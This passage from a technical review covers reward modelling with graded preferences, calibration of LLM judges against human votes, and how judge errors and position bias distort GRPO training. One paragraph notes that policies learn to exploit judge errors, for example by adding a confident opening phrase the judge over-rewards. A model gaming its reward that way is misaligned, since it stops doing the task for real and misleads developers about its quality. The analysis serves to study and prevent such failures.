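Only the soft label sets a target for the gap. Its loss is lowest at g = ln(p/(1 − p)), so the four labels imply gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. The target for "significantly better" is therefore 2.7 times the target for "slightly better". If the gap exceeds its target, training narrows it.

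A margin sets no such target, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. A larger margin keeps the pull strong at wider gaps. At a gap of 3, the pull is 0.50 for "significantly better" and 0.05 for "negligibly better". The gap stops growing only when labels contradict each other. If 75% of the labels on similar pairs favour A, ordinary training settles on a gap of 1.10, which corresponds to a 75% preference rate. A margin of 1 raises the gap to 1.78 and a margin of 3 raises it to 3.69, so the gap no longer matches the preference rate.

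A weight changes how many votes a label counts as. If all the labels on similar pairs have the same grade, the weight cancels out and the gap is 1.10 again. The weight matters when grades conflict. One "significantly better" for A against one "slightly better" for B counts as three votes to one, which also gives a gap of 1.10.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of these rules follows from a model of how people choose grades. Developers also have to retune the numbers whenever the grades change.

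### Learning the boundaries between grades

An alternative is to learn from the data where one grade ends and the next begins. In HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, annotators grade each pair of responses from 3 (A is much better) to −3 (B is much better), with 0 for a tie. Six thresholds divide the range of possible quality gaps between A and B into seven intervals, one for each grade. The model assumes that an annotator perceives the gap with logistic noise and reports the grade for the interval that contains the perceived gap.

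Suppose the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and that A's reward is 1 higher than B's. The probability of a grade is the difference between two values of the logistic function, one for each end of its interval. For grade 2, it is σ(3 − 1) − σ(1.5 − 1) = 0.881 − 0.622 = 25.8%:

| Grade | Interval | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | above 3 | 11.9% |
| 2 | 1.5 to 3 | 25.8% |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 24.5% |
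| 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 19.5% |
| −1 | −1.5 to −0.5 | 10.7% |
| −2 | −3 to −1.5 | 5.8% |
| −3 | below −3 | 1.8% |

With only one threshold on each side, this is Rao and Kupper's model of ties.

Training adjusts the rewards and thresholds together, using one of two losses. The likelihood loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed grade. In the example, it is 1.35 for a label of 2 and 4.02 for a label of −3. The all-threshold loss does not require a model of how annotators err. It sums a penalty for each of the six thresholds, and each penalty is large if the gap is on the wrong side of that threshold. For a label of 2, the gap should be above the threshold at 1.5 but is only 1, so that threshold contributes 0.97 of the total loss of 1.87.

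The formula for the all-threshold loss, as printed, assigns the same interval to a tie and a grade of 1. This may only be a notation error, but if the code had the same error, it would have put this loss at a disadvantage in the experiments.

Both losses need regularization because, once every training pair is in its correct interval, scaling up all rewards and thresholds always lowers the loss further, so no finite solution is best. In the example, a label of 1 has a probability of 24.5%. Doubling all rewards and thresholds keeps the gap in the correct interval but raises the probability to 46%, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 99%. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. With λ at 0, the thresholds and rewards kept growing throughout training, while setting λ to 1 made the thresholds settle within the first 100,000 steps.

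### What the learned thresholds add

The experiments trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench, another set of answer pairs with known winners. Averaging the six published results for each method gives:

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood loss, symmetric thresholds | 0.785 | 0.638 |
| Weight | 0.768 | 0.620 |
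| Margin | 0.754 | 0.628 |
| All-threshold loss | 0.753 | 0.607 |
| Likelihood loss, free thresholds | 0.751 | 0.601 |
| Soft label | 0.738 | 0.599 |

The best method forces the thresholds for B to mirror those for A, which leaves three numbers to learn instead of six. It came first in seven of the twelve comparisons. The other two ordinal methods did no better on average than simple margins, so learning the thresholds isn't enough by itself. The experiments used a single random seed, and differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

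The symmetric model also predicted the strength of preferences. On HelpSteer3 validation data, it got about 55% of grades exactly right and was within one level on about 85%. On 448 held-out test pairs from HelpSteer2, the figures were 29.7% and 72.5%. Random guessing would be within one level at most 43% of the time.

A developer who already has a reward model might prefer to keep it and fit only the thresholds. When Afsharrad and colleagues tried this with models trained by the three simple rules, at most 16.1% of test grades were exactly right, about the same as random guessing. But they fitted the thresholds on the pairs used to train the reward models, where the gaps are probably larger than on new pairs, so thresholds fitted on fresh pairs might do better.

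They also report that the symmetric model made 282 errors on RewardBench, against 433 for ordinary Bradley–Terry training, and that the average reward gap on those errors fell from 3.83 to 0.50. The lower error count is solid evidence of an improvement, but the smaller gap is harder to interpret because regularization shrinks all the rewards, including the correct ones.

### Grades as shares of people

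In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) keep the soft label but define its value as the share of the population that would prefer the first answer. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% would prefer it, so the label can be used directly in the loss as 0.75.

The method assumes that the labels for a pair average out to the true share of people who prefer A. Suppose that share is 80%. With two options, 80% of annotators answer 1 and 20% answer 0. With a tie option worth 0.5, 60% can answer 1 and 40% can answer 0.5. With five levels, 80% can answer 0.75 and 20% can answer 1. The average is 0.8 in all three cases, but the variance of a single label falls from 0.16 to 0.06 to 0.01.

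Liu and colleagues prove that all such scales lead to the same expected loss, and that finer ones make it easier to learn from a limited sample. In their experiments, five levels gave more accurate reward models than three or two, on both similar and new kinds of data.

The assumption is doubtful for an LLM judge because repeated calls to one judge share most of their errors, while the errors of different annotators may cancel out in a crowd. A developer can put the 75% definition in the judge's prompt, but still has to check whether people agree with the verdicts 75% of the time.

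### Allowing for noisy prompts

The same grade may also deserve less trust on some prompts. If a request is vague, for example, annotators may disagree about the winner even when each of them has a strong preference. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, add a scale q for each prompt, which is larger where preferences look noisier. They combine it with DPO's implicit score gap g and the grade's margin m in two ways:

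g/q − m

(g − m)/q

If g is 2, m is 1 and q is 2, then g/q − m is 0 and (g − m)/q is 0.5. Under the first formula, a noisy prompt needs a larger gap to clear the margin. Under the second, every prompt needs the same gap, and q only reduces the penalty for missing it.

Most prompts in the training data have only one pair of answers, which isn't enough to tell a large q from a small gap. Khorasani and colleagues therefore train a small network to predict q from features of the prompt. The network learns from five pilot policies, each tested on prompts held out from its own training.

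Their strongest version uses (g − m)/q and corrects for answer length. A Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model trained with it beat ordinary DPO, as scored by a reward model, with win rates of 68.0% on one set of HelpSteer3 prompts and 65.3% on a larger one. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, its length-controlled win rate was 21.6% with GPT-4.1 as the judge, against 16.4% for DPO. These comparisons change the margin, the scale and the treatment of length together, so they don't show how much the grades contributed.

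### Calibrating a judge's grades on human votes

All these methods take the grades from people or assume that they mean what people mean by them. When an LLM judge supplies the grades, a small set of human votes can show what each grade is worth:

1. Draw pairs from the task the labels are for, with the same kinds of prompts and answers.
2. Run the judge in both orders and combine the two grades.
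3. Have people pick a winner for each pair without seeing the judge's verdict. They don't need to give a grade.
4. For each grade, calculate the share of human votes that agree with the judge's winner, counting a tie as half.
5. If a stronger grade has a lower share than a weaker one, merge them.
6. Use the shares as soft labels in training, and check them on labelled pairs held back for the purpose.

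Suppose people agree with the judge's winner 58% of the time when it says "slightly better" and 86% of the time when it says "much better". The log-odds are ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.32 and ln(0.86/0.14) = 1.82, so "much better" should count 5.6 times as much as "slightly better", and a ratio of three to one would be too low. The published soft labels of 0.75 and 0.95 have log-odds of 1.10 and 2.94, which are both too high for this judge.

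Calibration changes the strength of a label but usually not the winner. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) show this in *Quantiles, Not Points* for pointwise scores on a five-point scale. Their preferred method matches the judge's distribution of scores to the human one. For instance, if 60% of the judge's scores are 4 or lower and 60% of the human scores are 3 or lower, a 4 from the judge becomes a 3. Across four judges and five datasets, this reduced the median error by 31%, to 0.53 points. The rank correlation with human scores stayed at 0.49, because a mapping that preserves the scores' order cannot correct a wrong ranking.

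### How many votes, and when to collect new ones

The number of human votes limits how precisely the developer can know each grade's strength. For the invented judge, with one vote per pair, the 95% intervals for the gaps are roughly:

| Pairs per grade | "Slightly better" | "Much better" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.07 to 0.72 | 1.25 to 2.38 |
| 400 | 0.12 to 0.52 | 1.53 to 2.10 |

With 100 pairs, the developer can't rule out that "slightly better" is no more informative than a coin flip. Establishing that the grade carries any information takes about 150 pairs, and even with 400 the ratio between the two grades remains uncertain.

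Pointwise scores seem to need fewer labels. In Subasic and colleagues' experiments, the typical error after 100 human scores was about 9% above the lowest error in the same run, and after 200 it was 5% to 6% above. For methods that fit all the data at once, ten times as many labels reduced the error by only 4.3%. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fits corrections for judges on a similar number of labelled examples, from 20 to 320. It measures calibration error and accuracy separately, which is sensible because a correction can improve one without the other.

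A calibration also goes out of date. Suppose 40% of the pairs that the judge labels "slightly better" have a real difference, and people agree with the judge on these 70% of the time. The other 60% have no real difference, so agreement on them is 50%, which brings overall agreement to the 58% in the example. As training improves the policy, its answers may become more alike, until only 10% of these pairs have a real difference. Agreement then falls to 52% and the gap falls from 0.32 to 0.08, though neither the judge nor its prompt has changed. During a long training run, the developer should therefore collect some new votes on the current policy's answers. A new judge model or prompt also requires a new calibration.

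A grade's reliability can also differ by topic. The 58% might be an average of 66% for factual questions and 50% for creative writing, where the grade would be no better than chance. Subasic and colleagues recommend a separate calibration for each task. None of their methods worked well on BiGGen Bench, where every item has its own rubric.

Splitting the votes by topic leaves few in each group, so it helps to pull each estimate towards the overall rate. If people agree with the judge on 14 of 20 pairs in one topic, the raw share is 70%. Adding 50 imaginary pairs at the overall rate of 58% gives (14 + 29)/70 = 61%, a safer label until more votes arrive.

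### If annotators use the grades inconsistently

The procedure above asks people only to pick a winner, which largely avoids the problem that people also use grades inconsistently. One annotator's "slightly better" may be another's "much better", in which case there is no true strength of preference for the judge to match. The judge supplies the grades, and the human votes are used to calibrate them.

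The objection matters more for methods that learn from human grades. Afsharrad and colleagues tested this by randomly moving every label in the training data up or down one level. The average RewardBench score hardly changed: it stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels. This is reassuring, but it also suggests that exact grades add little when the goal is only to pick the winner. Replacing labels with random ones did more harm, although the model still learned something when half of them were replaced.

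People also misjudge which answer is better, which makes the judge's grades look less reliable than they are. If each vote is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the judge, a judge that is right 95% of the time agrees with only 86% of the votes. The label should be 0.86 to predict how people vote and 0.95 to predict which answer is better. Collecting several votes per pair helps distinguish these two probabilities.

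### Separating order effects from disagreement with people

A calibration can also mix up two kinds of judge error. The 58% might be an average of 52% when the judge favours the answer shown first and 64% when it favours the second, which points to a position bias. Or the judge might treat both positions alike but favour different qualities than people do. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates the two errors separately and ranks systems using many verdicts from several judges and fewer human votes.

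DIAL first gives each judge its own score for every system and its own position shift β. It then extracts from these scores a single consensus scale and the main ways the judges differ. Cai and colleagues remove the shift before combining anything, because win rates averaged over the two presentation orders generally don't fit a Bradley–Terry model.

In the simplest version, DIAL then assumes that people's scores are the judges' consensus multiplied by a single parameter, which it estimates from human votes. Ranking 20 systems from human votes alone requires estimating 19 parameters. The expected excess log loss is the number of estimated parameters divided by twice the number of votes. With 400 votes, that is 0.024 for human votes alone and 0.001 for DIAL.

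If people and judges really disagree, the disagreement offsets some or all of the saving. With 20 systems, relying on the consensus is still worthwhile as long as the disagreement adds less than 9/n to the loss per comparison, where n is the number of human votes. This limit falls from 0.0225 with 400 votes to about 0.003 with 3,200, so there is less reason to rely on the judges as the number of human votes grows.

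Nobody knows the size of the disagreement in advance, so the adaptive version of DIAL minimizes

human loss + λ × judge loss

DIAL uses only the human votes when λ is 0, and when λ is infinite it determines the consensus from the judges before using the votes. It picks the λ that lets the model best predict each human vote from all the others, using an approximation that avoids refitting the model for every vote.

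Both sources of uncertainty go into the final error bars. If there were only one number to estimate, the formula for its variance would be

(1/n) × (I_H + λ²τI_L) / (I_H + λI_L)²

where I_H and I_L are the information in one human vote and one judge verdict, and τ is the number of votes divided by the number of verdicts. Take 400 votes and 4,000 verdicts that are equally informative, and a λ of 10, which gives every comparison the same weight. The fraction is 11/121. A developer who treated the judges' scores as exact would leave out the term with τ and get 1/121, making the error bars 3.3 times too narrow. The theory behind these error bars assumes a λ chosen in advance and human scores that truly follow the structure learned from the judges.

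Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, another set of human comparisons. When nearly all pairs appeared in one order, a simple pooled ranking became much worse, but DIAL stayed stable. DIAL also still worked well when they added eight artificial judges that responded only to position. On Chatbot Arena, it took 800 human votes to reliably produce a finite ranking from votes alone, while DIAL agreed well with held-out votes after using far fewer. A simpler method that aggregates the human votes and then calibrates the judges' consensus to them was about as good as DIAL once it had 800 votes, and slightly better at 3,200.

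With only 2,000 judge verdicts, the version that fixes the consensus first hardly improved as human votes accumulated, while the adaptive version kept improving. DIAL has no model of ties and treats all people as one population. It also scores whole systems, so it does not directly produce a label for a single pair of answers. A developer working with grades can still follow the same sequence, removing the position shift before comparing the judge with people.

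### Where the judge's confidence should come from

A grade is a coarse statement of confidence, and a developer can get a finer one from the judge's token probabilities, from a probability that the judge states in words, or from repeated verdicts. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared token probabilities with stated ones on 490 pairs. For each range of probabilities, the table shows the average probability given to A and how often A was really better:

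| Range | Stated probability | A better | Token probability | A better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8–1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The average error over the five ranges was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. Most token probabilities were in the top or bottom range, where the judge was far too confident. Stated confidence is not reliable either. When Landesberg asked for 95% confidence intervals around scores, the intervals contained the reference score only 74% of the time.

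This is consistent with the finding of Wang and colleagues that averaging over token probabilities picks winners more accurately, because a judge can favour the right answer and still assign it too high a probability. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides the log-odds by a constant fitted on human labels. In Landesberg's data, dividing by about six would roughly calibrate the top and bottom ranges.

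*Who can we trust?* (2026) instead learns a reliability factor for each judge in a panel, without human labels. The two corrections are equivalent if a judge's probabilities fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. But this factor depends on the judge's consistency, so a judge that consistently favours long answers could still get a high one.

Repeated verdicts work even when the provider hides token probabilities. If 20 calls give 9 wins for A, 8 ties and 3 wins for B, Davidson's model of ties puts the gap between the answers at ln(9/3) = 1.10. Three wins for A, 16 ties and one win for B give the same gap, but that estimate rests on only four decided verdicts, and the many ties suggest that the answers are close. Calibration on human votes can use both the gap and the share of ties. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) cites a 2025 method that calibrates repeated samples with this model. *EigenBench*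 (2025) fits a version with a separate tie parameter for each judge, so that a judge's tendency to call ties isn't mistaken for evidence that the answers are equal.

A judge can give the same verdict 20 times and be wrong each time. In Landesberg's test on 500 prompts, wrong selections were slightly less common on prompts where repeated scores varied more. The judge's stated intervals were more useful, because wider intervals went with more errors. A developer can calibrate any confidence measure like a grade, by sorting the pairs into ranges of confidence and counting how often people agree with the judge in each range.

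With enough labels, the developer can train the judge to give calibrated verdicts. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) does this with a reward that is highest on average when the judge's stated probability equals the true preference rate. It compares training on 5,000 prompts with ten labels each and on 50,000 prompts with one label each. Even single labels can teach the judge the true rate. For example, if the penalty is the squared error and 70% of labels favour A, a judge that answers 0.7 has a lower average penalty than one that answers 1, even though each label is 0 or 1. The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the judges learned to match another model's preferences, which may differ from people's.

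For pointwise scores, *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge with a reward that falls with the squared distance between its expected score and the reference score. If the reference score is 5, the penalty is 1 for a prediction of 4 and 16 for a prediction of 1, whereas a reward for exact matches treats both as equally wrong. With Qwen3-32B, this method raised the correlation with reference scores by 8.4 points over the same model trained only on examples. In a direct comparison, training on exact matches led to lower correlations than REAL.

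## What judge noise does to reinforcement learning

Even a calibrated judge makes mistakes, and in reinforcement learning every mistake goes into a reward. The effect is easiest to follow when the judge only says yes or no to whether an answer is correct. Call ρ0 the false-positive rate, the probability that the judge says yes to a wrong answer, and ρ1 the false-negative rate, the probability that it says no to a right one. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, its expected reward is

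ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) × p

An error-free judge would give an average reward of p, the probability that an answer is right. Suppose instead that the judge accepts wrong answers with probability ρ0 = 0.2 and rejects right ones with probability ρ1 = 0.1. A right answer then gets 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to 0.7. The constant ρ0 in the average reward does no harm, because GRPO subtracts the group mean. Training still pushes towards right answers on average, as long as ρ0 + ρ1 is less than 1.

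The shrinkage from 1 to 0.7 would also be harmless if GRPO's division by the standard deviation simply stretched the rewards back. But that standard deviation now includes the judge's noise. What remains of the signal is the correlation between the given and the true reward:

(1 − ρ0 − ρ1) × √(p(1 − p)) / √(μ(1 − μ))

Here μ is the expected reward from the first formula. For the same judge on three prompts:

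| Answers that are right, p | Answers the judge accepts, μ | Accepted answers that are right | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83% | 98% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 55% | 82% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 27% | 33% | 0.47 |

The judge's error rates are the same in every row, but its rewards are much noisier on the hard prompt because wrong answers are so common there that false rewards outnumber true ones two to one. The number of answers needed for an equally precise update grows roughly as one over the squared correlation. By that rule, the noise doubles the number at p = 50% and multiplies it by about 4.5 at p = 10%.

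El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that GRPO's average update is the noise-free update multiplied by this correlation. They also show that noise lowers the success rate at which training settles, because it weakens the signal relative to the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. How much the success rate falls depends heavily on the weight of that penalty. In their formula, with a starting success rate of 30% and a penalty weight of 1, an error-free judge would bring the policy close to 100%, while the judge in the table would bring it to 65%. With a penalty weight of 0.1, both would bring it close to 100%.

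### Correcting for known error rates

If the developer knows ρ0 and ρ1, there is a simple way to undo the bias in the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues adapt it from work on noisy labels in classification:

corrected reward = (given reward − ρ0) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)

For our judge, a yes now earns a reward of 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 and a no earns −0.2/0.7 = −0.29. A right answer gets a yes 90% of the time, so its average reward is 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1. A wrong answer's average reward is 0. These averages are correct, although individual rewards are as noisy as before.

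This correction restores the size of the average update in Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It changes nothing in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancel any shift or rescaling of the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the divisor. They estimate the variance of the true rewards by subtracting the variance expected from the judge's errors from the variance of the corrected rewards. At p = 10%, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.40, of which 0.31 is judge noise. Dividing by √0.09 instead of √0.40 roughly doubles the advantages on that prompt.

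This estimate is unreliable for small groups. If the judge accepts one answer out of eight, the estimated variance is −0.09. A variance can't be negative, so the algorithm has to substitute a small positive number. For our judge, that happens in 24% of groups at p = 10%, where the correction matters most.

The experiments covered mathematics and code, where programs could check the final accuracy. In some runs the researchers flipped correct rewards at known rates, and in others they used existing reward models with scores cut into yes and no. A selection of the results for Dr. GRPO:

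| Policy | Source of the errors (ρ0, ρ1) | No errors | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Artificial (0.2, 0.3) | 74.3% | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Artificial (0.1, 0.2) | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Artificial (0.3, 0.4) | 52.8% | 52.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Artificial (0.3, 0.4) | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM (0.02, 0.39) | | 52.5% | 59.2% |
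| Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B, code (0.53, 0.23) | | 9.0% | 10.5% |

The correction helped in all 22 published comparisons of this kind, so it is probably useful, but it is less clear that it works by removing noise. The experiments used one pair of error rates for all prompts, and in Dr. GRPO the correction then only multiplies every advantage by the same number, 1.43 for our judge. This gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the second row, the corrected policy beat the one trained without errors, which removing noise can't explain. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization. An uncorrected run with a weaker penalty would be a good test of whether the extra weight on the reward explains the improvement.

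The results for ordinary GRPO happen to show how much accuracy can vary by chance. The researchers argue that correcting the rewards but keeping the usual divisor should have no effect. Yet with one reward model, accuracy was 76.5% without the correction and 72.8% with it, a difference of 3.7 points between two runs of what is mathematically the same method. The full correction, with the new divisor, reached 79.1%, a gain of 2.7 points, which is smaller than that difference.

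The researchers estimated the error rates ρ0 and ρ1 by setting aside 20% of the training problems, altering half of the reference answers to make them wrong, and counting the reward model's mistakes. For the grade-school mathematics set this gave 747 right and 747 wrong answers, enough under their bound to estimate 1 − ρ0 − ρ1 to within about 20%. But an answer with a changed number may be easier to catch than the policy's own mistakes, which also change during training.

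The correction also assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept every wrong answer to a prompt. Suppose a fifth of wrong answers open with a confident phrase, and the judge accepts 60% of those and 10% of the rest. The overall rate is still 0.2. After the correction, wrong answers with the phrase earn 0.57 on average and those without it earn −0.14, so the policy gets more reward by adding the phrase. Policies do learn to exploit such errors, as the next section describes.

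Another approach keeps the rewards as they are and changes how training uses them. In *VIMPO*, Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026) replace GRPO's single advantage per answer with a separate one for each token, calculated from how far the policy has moved from its starting copy. When they flipped 25% of the rewards in mathematics training, both methods got worse, but VIMPO stayed ahead of GRPO.

### Position bias inside a group

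A common pairwise set-up compares each answer in the group with one reference answer and uses the judge's probability that the answer wins as the reward. The position shift β then enters every reward, with a plus sign if the answer comes first and a minus sign if it comes second.

If every answer comes first in its comparison with the reference, the position bias nearly disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean. Suppose β = 0.6 and there are two answers, one as good as the reference and one better by 0.4. An unbiased judge would score them 0.500 and 0.599, while the biased judge scores them 0.646 and 0.731. The order stays the same, and the difference shrinks only from 0.099 to 0.085.

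Mixing the slots within a group is worse. If two answers are both exactly as good as the reference, the one shown first gets 0.646 and the one shown second gets 0.354, a false difference of 0.29. In a group of eight equally good answers, four in each slot, GRPO turns these scores into advantages of +1 and −1, so the entire update rewards being shown first.

Randomizing the slot for each answer prevents position bias from favouring any kind of answer on average, since a policy can't choose its slot. The bias still creates false differences in reward within each group, which act as noise. How much this matters depends on the type of reward. If the reward is a single win or loss and the judge's calls vary at random, an answer as good as the reference wins half the time with or without the bias, so random slots add no variance. If the reward is a probability, an unbiased judge would give all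 such answers 0.5, so the bias causes all the spread in their rewards.

In the example, judging each answer in both orders and averaging gives both answers 0.5, but requires twice as many judge calls. Keeping all answers to a prompt in the same slot gets most of that benefit without the extra calls, so it is the better default when β is moderate.

When the shift is extreme, neither method helps if the rewards are wins and losses. At β = −4.70, the value for Claude Haiku 4.5 on news summaries, an answer as good as the reference wins only 0.9% of the time when it is shown first. In 93% of groups of eight such answers, all eight lose. Judging both orders gives nearly every answer one win and one loss. The developer would need to use log-odds as the reward or switch to another judge.

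### When a tie is better than a difference

The policy learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. A judge that produces fewer such groups is not necessarily better, because noise also breaks ties.

On the prompt where the policy is right 10% of the time, all the answers are wrong in 43% of groups of eight, and an error-free judge would correctly give no signal for those groups. The judge with a false-positive rate of 0.2 accepts at least one wrong answer in 83% of them. If it accepts just one, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38. The share of groups with equal rewards falls from 43% to 8%, but most of this apparent improvement is training on the judge's mistakes.

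### Verdict formats and the policies they train

Zhang and colleagues ran the most detailed test of how a judge's format affects the trained policy, using the rubric rewards described earlier. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, sampling eight answers per question. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the more capable GPT-OSS-20B. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then scored the policies on four test sets.

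In the standard format, the judge looks at one criterion at a time, writes a critique, and answers true or false. The researchers varied this by asking for a score from 0 to 10, by moving the critique after the verdict or dropping it, and by putting all the criteria into one call. Averaging the eight published scores for each judge, and the tie rates over the first 80 training steps, gives:

| Format | Score, 3B judge | Tied pairs | Score, 20B judge | Tied pairs |
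|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false, critique first | 0.341 | 33% | 0.352 | 32% |
| True/false, verdict first | 0.359 | 39% | 0.353 | 31% |
| True/false, no critique | 0.349 | 40% | 0.350 | 41% |
| True/false, all criteria in one call | 0.329 | 50% | 0.348 | 34% |
| Score from 0 to 10 | 0.344 | under 33% | 0.363 | under 32% |

A tied pair is two answers in the same group with equal total rewards. Groups where all eight rewards were equal were much rarer, between 3% and 8% in the standard format, because each reward sums several criteria.

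Scores from 0 to 10 trained a better policy than true/false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons. They did better in seven of eight comparisons with the stronger judge and three of eight with the weaker one. They also reduced tied pairs in every setting, and Zhang and colleagues think the finer rewards probably explain the better policies. However, the prompt for true/false verdicts asks for the explanation first, while the printed prompt for 0–10 scores lists the score first, so the order may have changed along with the scale. When the true/false verdict also came before the explanation, the 0–10 scores still look better with the 20B judge (0.363 against 0.353) but worse with the 3B judge (0.344 against 0.359).

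Moving the critique after the verdict gave the best or joint best policy in all eight settings with the 3B judge and in four of eight with the 20B judge. The researchers suggest that a weak judge writes faulty critiques and then follows them. That would explain why critique-first does badly, but not why verdict-first also beat having no critique at all. A model writes from left to right, so a later critique can't change the verdict, and the advantage over no critique must come from the changed instructions or from chance.

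Tie rates were a poor guide to how well the trained policies performed. With the 3B judge, putting the verdict first produced more ties than putting the critique first in all four training settings, but better policies on all eight tests. The clearest case is Qwen3-1.7B trained on medicine with the 20B judge. Without critiques, 69% of pairs were tied and 39% of groups had no signal, compared with 36% and 8% when the verdict came before the critique. Yet the two trained policies scored within 0.002 of each other on both medical tests.

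Judging all criteria in one call saves money but was better in only 6 of 16 comparisons. The worst case was Qwen3-1.7B on science with the 3B judge, where tied pairs rose from 26% to 64%. That judge also became more lenient, particularly on criteria early or in the middle of the list. The 20B judge was much less affected.

A further experiment with a 7-billion-parameter policy gave broadly similar results. Scores from 0 to 10 beat true/false verdicts on three of four tests. Giving the verdict before the critique also beat the reverse order on three, but on the fourth it scored 0.498 against 0.533, a larger difference than any of its gains.

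The researchers also checked the verdicts against the majority of three stronger models, and found that more accurate verdicts did not always train better policies. With the 20B judge, the 0–10 scores were less accurate than the true/false verdicts in all four settings, but the policies trained on them won seven of the eight comparisons. The way the researchers measured accuracy may partly explain this. A true/false verdict is either right or wrong, while a score loses 0.1 for each point it differs from the stronger models' average. A judge that scored every answer two points too low would therefore lose 0.2 in accuracy, but training would not suffer.

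The formula at the start of this section gives another reason to expect a mismatch. Suppose 80% of answers meet a criterion. A judge that always says yes is 80% accurate, but its ρ0 is 1 and its ρ1 is 0, so 1 − ρ0 − ρ1 is zero and the policy learns nothing. A judge with a ρ0 of 0.20 and a ρ1 of 0.25 is only 76% accurate, yet it gives answers that meet the criterion 0.55 more reward on average than answers that don't. A developer choosing a judge for training should therefore compare judges by their two error rates or, better, by how well they rank answers to the same prompt.

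### Rewards from rankings

Since GRPO uses only the differences in reward within a group, a developer can ask the judge to rank the answers instead of scoring them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *RRC* that ranking suits judges that reason before their verdict, because these judges' probabilities carry little information about how much better an answer is. When they trained a reward model to score single answers after reasoning, 88% of its probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

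One version of RRC compares every pair of answers and gives each answer 0.1 per win, so eight answers require 28 comparisons and receive rewards between 0 and 0.7. It randomizes the order of the two answers in each comparison. To repair circular preferences, RRC collects several votes per pair, accepts the preferences with the largest majorities first, and skips any that would complete a circle. The other version counts each answer's wins against a fixed set of anchors, which are answers an earlier model generated in advance.

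With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy and a judge of the same size, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 35.8% when the reward was the judge's probability that an answer beat a reference answer. It was 38.7% when the reward was based on wins over the other answers and 39.4% when it was based on wins over anchors. Taking the majority of eight votes per comparison raised the last two rates to 40.0% and 41.3%.

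More comparisons would reduce noise under any method, so a fair test has to give the older reward the same number of judge calls. Wang and colleagues ran this test with a smaller judge. Repeated votes against the reference answer reached 32.8% and averaged probabilities reached 30.1%, while the two RRC versions reached 36.4% and 35.8%. This is good evidence that the variety of opponents matters, and it fits the earlier finding that repeated votes from one judge share most of their errors.

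Anchors save comparisons only if there are fewer than half as many anchors as answers. The paper presents them as a way to save comparisons, but its main experiments used eight anchors and eight answers, which takes 64 comparisons instead of 28.

*RankBuffer* keeps a short list of past answers for each prompt, ordered from worst to best. The judge reads a new answer and says where in the list it belongs. If several new answers land in the same gap, one more call puts them in order. The final ranking becomes evenly spaced rewards from −1 to 1. New answers join the list when they are better or worse than everything on it, or when a gap gets crowded, so the list can keep up with an improving policy. In a comparison with Qwen3-8B as the policy, averaged over four benchmarks of open-ended writing and chat:

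| Reward | Average score | Judge calls | Judge tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scores | 53.1 | 31,400 | 25 million |
| RRC, every pair | 57.7 | 104,000 | 201 million |
| RankBuffer | 57.3 | 36,900 | 89 million |
| RankBuffer, same gap counts as a tie | 54.3 | 31,000 | 74 million |

RankBuffer needs only slightly more calls than pointwise scoring, but each call is longer because it includes the list. Breaking the ties added 2.9 points, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that tie rates predicted little. The anchor version of RRC scored only 51.6 in this rerun, below pointwise scoring. The rerun used answers from a public dataset as anchors, and the policy may have become so much better than them that it won every comparison and got no signal.

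The same model was the judge in both training and the final evaluation. Some of the gains could therefore come from the policy learning this judge's preferences, which would happen faster with a sharper ranking signal.

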